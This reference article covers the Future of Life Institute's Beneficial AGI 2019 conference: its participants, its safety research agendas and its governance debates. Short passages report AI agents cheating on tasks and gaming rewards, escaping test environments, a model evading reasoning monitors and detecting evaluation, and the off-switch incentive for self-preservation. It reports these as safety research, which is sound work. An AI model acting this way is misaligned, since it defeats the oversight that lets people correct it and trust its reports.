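# Beneficial AGI 2019: the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference

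## The meeting, its predecessors and its participants

Beneficial AGI 2019 was an invitation-only meeting about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit organisation, held it in Puerto Rico from 2 to 7 January 2019. About 135 people took part, most of them from AI companies, universities, research institutes and foundations. They discussed what future to aim for with AGI, how to make it safe, and how to govern its arrival. FLI had held two earlier conferences on AI, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Later gatherings with similar names, such as the SingularityNET Foundation's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025*, are different events.

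### The institute and its earlier conferences

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the machine-learning researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to FLI's *About us*, its mission is to steer powerful technologies, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, away from large-scale risks and towards benefiting life. Volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. In 2026 the founders still make up the whole board, going by FLI's *Our people*, but FLI now has nearly 40 staff, about half of whom work on policy.

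The 2015 conference, in San Juan, aimed to identify research that could increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the law of autonomous systems, and whether an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement by AI, was science or fiction. Speakers included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. FLI kept the press out and applied what it called Chatham House Rules, under which nobody would share a talk or a statement without the speaker's permission. This was stricter than the usual Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it.

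After the meeting, FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called on researchers to work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. A document of suggested research directions accompanied it. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the count later passed 11,000. On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research the letter called for, with FLI to administer the grants, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

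By January 2017 the grant recipients had work to report, and FLI built its second meeting partly around them. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) described a two-day workshop for the recipients, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference for a broader group. FLI used this format again in 2019.

At Asilomar, FLI also wanted a text that the participants could agree on. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. The organisers condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list of principles, surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups reworked the principles, sometimes producing competing versions of the same one, and FLI then polled all the participants on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover both near-term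 issues such as privacy and long-term ones such as superintelligence. Under the principles, superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity. The principles have 5,720 signatures, and FLI's *Our history* records that California endorsed them in August 2018.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list of principles but objected to the one advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. He told Future of Life Institute staff that its wording seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He worried far more about lost jobs and about terrorists misusing AI, and thought the distant risk distracted from them. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He argued that, as in cryptography, people should assume the worst case and prepare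 for it, since little is lost if it never happens.

FLI's next conference went in Yampolskiy's direction, though for a reason that Weld might have accepted. In *Beneficial AGI 2019*, FLI's own account of the meeting, Gronlund (2019) explained that many groups, conferences and workshops had emerged in the previous few years to keep current and near-future AI safe and beneficial, so FLI wanted to look further ahead. It also wanted to go beyond reducing risks and ask how AGI could help create the best future for humanity.

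The earlier conferences in the series, in 2015 and 2017, each devoted one full day to human-level AI and superintelligence. The whole 2019 programme was about these subjects. Even the panel on work and income started from the assumption that AGI had made all humans unemployable.

### The programme

The evening reception on 4 January closed the workshop and opened the conference.

| Date (January 2019) | Part | Main business |
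|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 2, evening | Workshop | Reception, with three-word introductions |
| Thursday 3 | Workshop | Destination in the morning; technical safety in the afternoon |
| Friday 4 | Workshop | Strategy in the morning; action items in the afternoon |
| Friday 4, evening | Conference | Reception, dinner and posters |
| Saturday 5 | Conference | Overview talks in the morning; destination in the afternoon |
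| Sunday 6 | Conference | Technical safety in the morning; strategy and governance in the afternoon |
| Monday 7, morning | Conference | Action items, an electronic vote on their ranking, closing remarks |

The conference used "destination" to mean the long-term future that people should aim for with AGI. Technical safety meant research on building AGI that does what people intend. Strategy and governance covered how AGI might emerge, who might compete to build it, and what laws, institutions and agreements could help. Each theme was discussed first at the workshop and then with the wider group. FLI founders chaired the sessions both times, with Tegmark leading those on destination, Krakovna those on technical safety and Aguirre those on strategy.

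On Saturday morning, two speakers reported the workshop's results to the conference. David Krueger, a doctoral student at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, summarised the technical discussions, and Jessica Cussins, FLI's policy specialist, summarised those on strategy. FLI had also surveyed the participants and built the destination panels around the questions where their answers differed most.

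Much of the workshop took place in small groups, which brainstormed about destinations or worked through scenarios and then reported back. The conference relied on talks and short panels. Four of the five panels on the survey's controversies lasted 20 minutes, with three or four panellists and a moderator, and the fifth lasted 30. Panellists had time to state a position and perhaps answer one objection, so their remarks there are weak evidence of what they thought. The timetable left far more time for private conversation, with at least two hours after lunch on each full day for optional discussion groups and free time.

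### The FrieNDA and the published record

FLI ran the meeting under a "FrieNDA", an informal confidentiality agreement named by blending "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). It had done the same at Asilomar. Gronlund explained that, in practice, FLI posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. Kumar (2019) wrote in February, in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, that FLI would keep adding material as it was finished and approved.

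What came out covers a good part of the conference. FLI's page marks 21 talks, panels and debates as having a video, and eight of the talks also have slides. From the workshop there are no videos at all, only the slides of seven talks. Of the eight research talks there, the one without slides was Dylan Hadfield-Menell's, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a machine must learn a goal that only a person knows. FLI did record a podcast with him on the same subject at the meeting, which partly fills the gap. (Kumar's newsletter dates that recording to "Beneficial AGI 2018", evidently a slip.)

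Other items are listed in the programme but have no slides or video. They include Tegmark's opening talk on the destination theme, the summary of the participants' polls on long-term goals, Aguirre's talk on how AGI might emerge, a four-way debate on the best scenario for its arrival and early use, and the closing group discussion. A missing video does not necessarily mean that somebody refused consent, since FLI may not have filmed the session. People were probably frankest in the workshop's small groups, but the only public records of those discussions are the summaries that Krueger and Cussins gave and whatever participants chose to write later.

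### The participants

The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet of short biographies, has 135 entries, from Aguirre to Shivon Zilis, then a project director at Neuralink and Tesla. About 80 of the 135 also appear in the programme as speakers, panellists, moderators or session chairs. The booklet does not distinguish those who came for the workshop from those who came only for the conference. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Beneficial AGI 2019 Conference* (2019) names eleven participants with ties to that Cambridge centre, and all eleven have entries in the booklet, which provides a partial check on the list.

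A few affiliations in the programme do not match the biographies. Francesca Rossi worked for IBM and Shahar Avin for the Cambridge centre. Tim Hwang had left Google to direct an initiative on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT. Jason Matheny had left IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018.

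Among companies, DeepMind had the largest group, with 14 staff and an intern. Krakovna, Jan Leike and Ramana Kumar worked on safety there, while Iason Gabriel and Sean Legassick worked on ethics. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory, had six attendees, including the reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman and Daniela Amodei, who managed its natural-language team. Three people came from Tencent, the Chinese internet company, two from Google Brain and one from IBM.

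The heads of the leading laboratories seem to have stayed away. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the organising committee in 2015, and all three were on the programme at Asilomar in 2017, as were Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The 2019 booklet has no entries for any of the five, or for anyone from Facebook, Apple or Baidu, each of which had a speaker at Asilomar. Few participants, then, could have committed a major developer to anything, including agreements between companies.

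Many of the academics came from a few North American departments. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, attended from Berkeley, as did his colleague Anca Dragan and several doctoral students. Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud and Jimmy Ba came from Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, came from Montreal. Academics from outside computer science included the psychologist Joshua Greene of Harvard, the philosopher Peter Railton of Michigan, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield of Toronto.

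Many of the other participants worked at institutes devoted to AI safety, governance or catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Eric Drexler also worked and Allan Dafoe ran the Center for the Governance of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh headed the Cambridge centre. Nate Soares and Scott Garrabrant came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which worked on the mathematical theory of alignment. Participants from smaller organizations included Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of The Future Society.

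Some funders of this work also attended. Holden Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which gave away money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to his biography in the Future of Life Institute booklet, its grants supported OpenAI, Russell's centre, Mila, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All five had people at the meeting. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and the Cambridge centre, and had once invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. Andrew Serazin and Pranab Das came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and Natalie Cargill coordinated a group of donors who gave $70 million a year. Because donors and recipients were so closely connected, agreement at the meeting is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

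Eight participants worked at bodies based in mainland China. Three belonged to Tencent's research institute and specialised in law and policy; one of them, Jason Si, was also the company's deputy general counsel. Tiejun Huang chaired the computer science department at Peking University, Hang Su taught at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng studied brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bing Song directed the Beijing centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and Xiaohu Zhu had founded a company that teaches AI. The group included nobody from the Chinese government or from any large Chinese technology company other than Tencent.

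Few participants had government roles. Matheny sat on an official commission, Jared Brown was an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, and Cyrus Hodes advised the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman and former acting under secretary of defense, had returned to teaching. No serving minister, legislator or regulator is listed. Public figures were about as few: the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the poker champion and television presenter Liv Boeree, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

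Japan and Russia each had one or two participants. No biography lists a current post at an institution in Africa, South Asia, Latin America or Puerto Rico itself. No one attended from trade unions or the large human-rights organisations, although Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had both been on the policy panel at Asilomar.

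## How to make AGI safe: the competing research approaches

On the afternoon of 3 January, seven researchers each had 15 minutes to present their work on technical safety to the workshop. Gronlund's programme lists four of the talks under "human-in-the-loop" approaches, which use people's judgments to guide an AI system, and three under theory. The proposals divide a little differently. Some speakers wanted machines to learn what people want. Others thought researchers needed a better theory of agents before anyone built a powerful one. Eric Drexler, whose talk is listed under human-in-the-loop, argued that nobody needed to build a general agent at all.

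### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it, so somebody has to supply a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. If the rule is slightly wrong, the system can score well while behaving badly. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019) compares two famous examples of surprising behaviour. AlphaGo played move 37 in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and experts admired the move for its originality. In a racing game, a boat controlled by an AI system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Developers want systems that find original solutions without exploiting errors in the reward function.

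Leike's answer was reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had proposed two months earlier. People give feedback on what an agent does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on the model. Leike said openly that this approach assumes a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. He considered only one agent and one user, and set aside whose preferences should count, how to combine them and when an agent should disobey.

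Some outcomes are hard to evaluate too. To judge a piece of research, a person must know whether it is novel and well written, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. In recursive reward modelling, helper systems check these points and the person relies on their reports. Developers train each helper the same way, on a narrower task that people can judge more easily.

In *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019), Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that human feedback stops being a reliable training signal once AI systems do things too complex for people to judge. She proposed breaking hard questions into pieces that a person can check. For example, few people could oversee every detail of a large network's security, but the job can be divided into checking for attacks on servers, attacks on routers and interactions between them, and eventually into questions such as whether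 one line in a log file looks suspicious. In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Askell showed an example with expert debaters arguing about a quantum algorithm before a lay judge. One debater exposed a contradiction in the other's account by citing the opening line of a Wikipedia article, which the judge could check. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly short computations could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is far larger than such a judge could handle alone. Real people and trained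 models are much less dependable than this result assumes.

A system might also learn to please its judge without acquiring the goal the judge had in mind. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) separated outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) from inner alignment (whether the trained system actually pursues that objective). He found that earlier writing had often focused on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment.

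Training from human feedback has since become a standard step in making language models useful, so Leike's assumptions have held well enough for commercial products. They have held less well on hard tasks, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) still described supervising such tasks as a problem that everyone needed to solve. Debate also remained a research programme. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described debate between AI systems with a human moderator as his group's main agenda, and credited Askell among others. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so developers can apparently make cheating rare, though many have not.

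### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to change the definition of a successful AI system. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Russell and colleagues, describes this as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot has to learn what that reward is. In an interview recorded at the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he explained that a solution to the game consists of a teaching strategy for the person and a learning strategy for the machine.

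Stuart Russell gave the conference an example. A paperclip is worth 49 cents to a person and a staple 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know this and considers every division of the dollar between them equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the person were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. If she did that with the robot, it would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, worth $1.00, she gives up two cents to teach the robot that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

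Russell's argument about the off switch rests on the same reasoning. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch because, as Russell (2019) put it in *Provably Beneficial AI*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose instead that a machine is unsure of the objective and is considering an action equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the person it serves.

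| Choice | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and let an informed person decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5 |

The person allows the action if it is worth +10 and presses the switch if it is worth −20. A machine that aims only to benefit her therefore does best by leaving the decision to her.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which FLI helped to fund, proved the general result that deferring to a person who chooses rationally is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

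This depends heavily on the person, who must know whether the action is good for her and choose accordingly, and the machine must expect her to. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 5 − 15*e* in the example. That is negative if she errs more than a third of the time, and the machine then does better to switch itself off. If the stakes are reversed, so that the action is worth +20 or −10, the machine does better to act without consulting her above that same error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted the implication that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

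In the model, the machine has less incentive to defer to the person as it becomes more certain, but a designer who makes it more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and only then decide whether to act.

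Russell's slides list further difficulties with real people, who are inconsistent, emotional and sometimes nasty, and whose preferences change. He proposed giving no weight to sadism or envy, but someone has to make that moral judgment for the machine. Hadfield-Menell said that he had assumed fixed preferences and a fully observable world to make the mathematics tractable, and did not think either assumption was true. A machine is therefore "provably beneficial" only under a model's simplifying assumptions. Developers of today's leading systems have mostly relied on feedback and written principles, and have not built them around explicit probabilities about what a person wants.

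### Theory before construction

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned a more basic assumption, that an agent is cleanly separated from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) pointed out that standard models of rational action treat an agent this way, like a player looking down at a board. *Technical Workshop Summary* (Krueger, 2019) listed four ways in which a physical AI system differs from that player. It has no well-defined channels for input and output. It is smaller than the world it has to reason about, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. It can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings.

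A proof about the idealised player may therefore fail for a real machine. The off-switch game, for example, gives the robot exactly three options, but a physical robot might find a fourth. Hadfield-Menell said in his interview that embedded agency was the hardest approach to fit into his own framework. He did not fully understand its assumptions or how they related to the systems people were going to build. Recent events support Garrabrant's description of the problem more than they support any solution. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

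Victoria Krakovna worked on a narrower question: how to stop an agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Krakovna (2019), in *Measuring side effects*, defined side effects as disruptions to the environment that are unnecessary for achieving the objective. Breaking a vase while delivering a box is a side effect, whereas breaking eggs for an omelette is not. An agent could receive its usual reward minus a penalty for such disruptions, provided that someone can measure them. She set four requirements for a measure:

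- It should be general, so that the same measure works for carrying a box and for cleaning a room.
- It should be granular, with a larger penalty for more disruption.
- It should give the agent no reason to interfere with events that it did not cause, such as a person eating food.
- It should give the agent no reason to offset its own success. An agent that rescues a vase should not break it afterwards to restore the expected outcome.

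Any measure of an agent's impact needs a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent any change, even a person eating. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to undo what it has achieved. Krakovna instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

Her measure of the difference, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach. If R(*x*; *s*) is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, the penalty for being in *x* when the baseline is *b* is the average, over all states *s*, of max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0). Moving a vase adds little to the penalty because the agent can move it back, but breaking it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

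Krueger reported that the measure met all four requirements with the stepwise baseline, but might be intractable to compute. Krakovna tested it in toy environments and raised harder cases, such as a winding road, where "doing nothing" at the wheel causes a crash. She also asked whether the measure could work for AGI, and whether agents might simply learn from human feedback to avoid side effects. The Future of Life Institute (2018) acknowledged in a post on the same method that some harms leave future options intact. Krakovna still thought the idea relevant to catastrophe, and told the podcast AXRP (2021) that many of the disasters people fear from AGI can be seen as side effects.

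In the remaining theory talk, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind discussed formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property.

### Services instead of a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, began with the observation that AI systems perform tasks for people. Research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it, including the work of developing new AI services. The eventual result is a comprehensive set of services that covers everything people might want from AGI.

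In this framework, each service has a bounded task, limited resources and no goals beyond that task. Developers can separate learning from use, so that a service's abilities stay stable during use. They can also compare competing systems and have some criticise the proposals of others. Drexler still expected AI to improve AI, perhaps quickly, but through automated research managed by people rather than a single agent rewriting itself. He called autonomous AGI "needlessly risky". Krueger described the framework as a way of approaching safety problems, not a solution to them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written days after the conference, Ngo (2019) found the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions.

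General-purpose agents have spread anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Developers have found it worthwhile to build single models that can do many kinds of work with considerable autonomy.

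Drexler was more accurate about how AI would improve AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People still choose the tasks, and they buy the agents' work much like any other service. The risk Drexler hoped to avoid depends on how much longer and less supervised those tasks become.

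### Different reasons for concern

Researchers who disagreed about solutions may have had different problems in mind. Richard Ngo, who attended the conference, wrote in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) that he was struck by how varied the participants' reasons were for thinking AI safety important. He identified six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest.

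The oldest argument holds that a superintelligent system maximising almost any goal would seize control. Another is that nobody knows how to make an AI system adopt an intended goal, even if people could state it perfectly. A third is that economic competition could lead people to hand decisions to AI systems they can no longer understand or correct. Ngo added the worry that no human's values are safe to entrust with absolute power, and the danger of misuse and accidents. Ngo also argued that anything with effects as large as AGI's deserves study.

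Ngo's post is evidence of the range of views, but not a record of the sessions. He described the arguments as his own interpretations and traced several to earlier writers. He also thought the variety of arguments was a mild warning sign, since researchers who keep their conclusion while changing their reasons may be rationalising. But he noted that people in the 1930s could have had several reasons to fear nuclear weapons, some of them wrong, and still have been right to fear them.

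The arguments support different research approaches. Someone who fears a single maximiser has reason to welcome Drexler's AI services. Those services help less if the worry is competition, because companies could still hand over control one service at a time. If human values are themselves unreliable, even a machine that learns them perfectly is dangerous.

### Whether AGI would pursue one long-term goal

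The workshop's closing debate that day was about the maximiser argument. The speakers were Berkeley doctoral student Rohin Shah, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI and Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality. Krueger, who moderated, asked them whether there was still much chance of ending up with AGI that optimised for a single long-term goal if researchers already agreed that building AGI as an optimiser was a bad idea.

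Krueger's summary lists the main topics but not who took which side. The speakers spent much of the time on "inner optimisers", systems that acquire goals of their own during training. Ngo's post gives the standard analogy with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people want many other things. The speakers also discussed whether companies would have economic reasons to build AGI with long-term goals, and whether respect for other agents' autonomy could replace optimisation. Ngo names Shah and Drexler as critics of the idea that AGI must behave like a maximiser.

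METR's time horizons show that the economic incentive is real, at least for goals that take days, but not that a model keeps the same goal from one task to the next. It is hard to tell whether current models have hidden aims. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

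### How much a machine must know about human values

In *AGI Safety Research Agendas* on Sunday, Shah sorted the field by purpose. Some researchers try to limit what AGI can do, for instance by containing it or penalising side effects, and others try to make it actively helpful. Shah argued for treating these as different problems because most possible behaviours are not catastrophic, but most are not good either. Good outcomes therefore require a lot of information about people, while avoiding catastrophe "may not need much".

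The word "may" is important here because an AI system does not choose its behaviour at random. If the maximiser argument is right, powerful systems will tend towards the rare catastrophic behaviours, since control over resources helps with almost any goal. Shah's argument is much stronger for systems that are not maximisers, so it depends partly on the question he, Eckersley and Salamon debated at the workshop.

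Shah also described two routes to a helpful machine. It could learn people's preferences and accept correction as a result, as Russell hopes. Or it could first learn to accept correction and try to help, and learn preferences along the way. Shah placed amplification and debate on this second route. Anthropic has since adopted something like it. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of ethics when the two conflict, on the grounds that a model's values may be flawed. One developer's choice does not prove Shah's distinction sound, and a model still has to understand a good deal about people to know what would undermine them.

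### Near-term and long-term safety work

Neil Rabinowitz of DeepMind, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute debated whether work on present-day safety helps or hinders work on AGI. The Future of Life Institute (2018) had already argued that the two kinds of work attract different people and compete little for money or talent, though they may compete for media attention. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) later criticised the distinction itself as ambiguous and inconsistently used.

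At a workshop on safe machine learning a few months after the conference, panellists warned that near-term and long-term problems often look alike but their solutions may not transfer, according to a report by the Future of Life Institute (2019). Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones gives a false sense of security.

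Competition for resources now looks like the smaller worry, because the models in everyday use also raise the long-term concerns. The problem of transfer remains. Developers use monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model evaded such monitors better than its predecessor in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

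### Paths to AGI

All of this research involves a guess about what AGI will be like. Yoshua Bengio opened Sunday's session with a talk on the remaining challenges, then debated possible paths to AGI with Irina Higgins of DeepMind, Nick Bostrom and Yi Zeng. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, moderated. The four panelists came from different traditions. Higgins studied how neural networks can learn separate, reusable features of what they observe, Zeng worked on brain-inspired AI, and Bostrom had compared several routes to superintelligence, including whole-brain emulation.

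In his lecture *Deep Learning for AI* that September, Bengio (2019) argued that intelligence comes from a few general principles of learning, simple enough to describe compactly, rather than from a huge bag of tricks. He wanted to build on deep learning and correct its weaknesses.

Progress since then has come overwhelmingly from large neural networks and has not required emulating a brain. The agents in METR's tests are built on these networks. Researchers still disagree about whether larger models and more data are enough, and Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* records a Davos panel on that question at which Bengio spoke. By then he had founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and was working on what he calls "scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

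## What future to aim for, and whether rivals can cooperate

Even if a machine reliably did what people intended, they would still have to decide what to aim for. FLI called this the question of destination. The workshop's small groups discussed it first, and then Tegan Maharaj of Mila and Alex Zhu of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held a panel on where the groups agreed and where they still disagreed. The wider conference discussed the subject on Saturday.

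### The destination panels

Five of Saturday's panels took up the questions that had most divided participants in FLI's survey, and a sixth dealt with life after jobs.

| Question | Panellists | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Should we build superintelligence? | Tiejun Huang (Peking University), Tanya Singh (Future of Humanity Institute), Catherine Olsson (Google Brain), John Havens (IEEE, the engineers' association) | Joi Ito (MIT) |
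| What should happen to humans? | José Hernández-Orallo (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), Daniel Hernandez (OpenAI), De Kai (International Computer Science Institute), Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Carla Gomes (Cornell) |
| Who or what should be in control? | Gaia Dempsey (7th Future), El Mahdi El Mhamdi (EPFL, Lausanne), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) | Meia Chita-Tegmark (FLI) |
| Would we prefer AGI to be conscious? | Bart Selman (Cornell), Hiroshi Yamakawa (Dwango AI), Helen Toner (Center for the Governance of AI) | Andrew Serazin (Templeton) |
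| What goal should civilisation strive for? | Joshua Greene (Harvard), Nick Bostrom (Future of Humanity Institute), Amanda Askell (OpenAI) | Lucas Perry (FLI) |
| How can people get the income, influence, friends and purpose that jobs provide? | Gillian Hadfield (Toronto), Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn), James Manyika (McKinsey) | Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT) |

Gronlund links to videos of all six panels but gives no figures from the survey, so it is unclear whether participants split evenly on these questions or a minority dissented. FLI's earlier *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), which accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, does not resolve this because it asked the general public what future they wanted with AI.

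The five questions depend on one another. Anyone who would build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive task, must decide whether people should stay in charge and, if so, which people. The question of control is much easier for someone who would never build it. Consciousness matters because a conscious system might suffer and have moral claims of its own, and because if machines without consciousness replaced humanity, there might be nobody left to enjoy what they achieved. The Asilomar principles had not settled any of this. They state whom superintelligence should benefit, but a person can accept that and still hope that nobody ever builds it.

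That morning, Brian Tse of the Future of Humanity Institute had shown a slide with a forecast by Huang, one of the panellists. Huang was responding to the news that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed FLI's open letter, and he thought "this" would happen soon, perhaps within 15 to 30 years. Tse presented the remark as evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. It is about when AGI might come and does not show how Huang answered the panel's question.

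Allan Dafoe made a concrete proposal about income in his talk the same morning. Under a "windfall clause", a company would promise to distribute its profits above some very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. Making the promise should cost a company almost nothing, because profits on that scale are so unlikely. The clause would not directly provide the friends, influence and purpose that the panel also asked about.

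Dafoe also showed results from a survey of the American public, which Kumar dates to that January. Concern about highly capable AI was greatest among women, poorer people, the less educated and those without computer science experience. The conference's invitation list was largely researchers, professors and donors, so it probably included few people who fit all four descriptions. Even full results from a survey of attendees would therefore have shown disagreement within a narrow group.

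### Why AI is hard to govern

No company or country can choose the future alone if a rival may build something else first, so the choice is partly a question of governance. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe gave "AI governance" two meanings. Descriptively, it is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions about AI, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. A country with no AI laws still has AI governance in the descriptive sense, because its companies and researchers still make decisions about AI.

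Dafoe expected good governance to be difficult because AI is a general-purpose technology, one that transforms economic, social and military life all at once. He listed eight properties that make it hard to govern:

- Its harms and benefits are diffuse.
- Uncertainty is high.
- The problem moves fast.
- Some achievements are irreversible.
- Responsibility is unclear.
- The technology is dual-use and broadly available.
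- It is highly technical.
- Developers have competitive incentives.

He used the same list to explain what he and Remco Zwetsloot called structural risks, which people miss if they look only for accidents and misuse. In a talk later that year, Tse gave an example. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. According to Tse, competition helped cause the crash, because the engineers had switched off the emergency braking for fear that its sensitivity would make them look bad beside their competitors.

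Dafoe drew a historical parallel with nuclear physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Fermi's approach keeps scientists from overclaiming but may leave a government unprepared.

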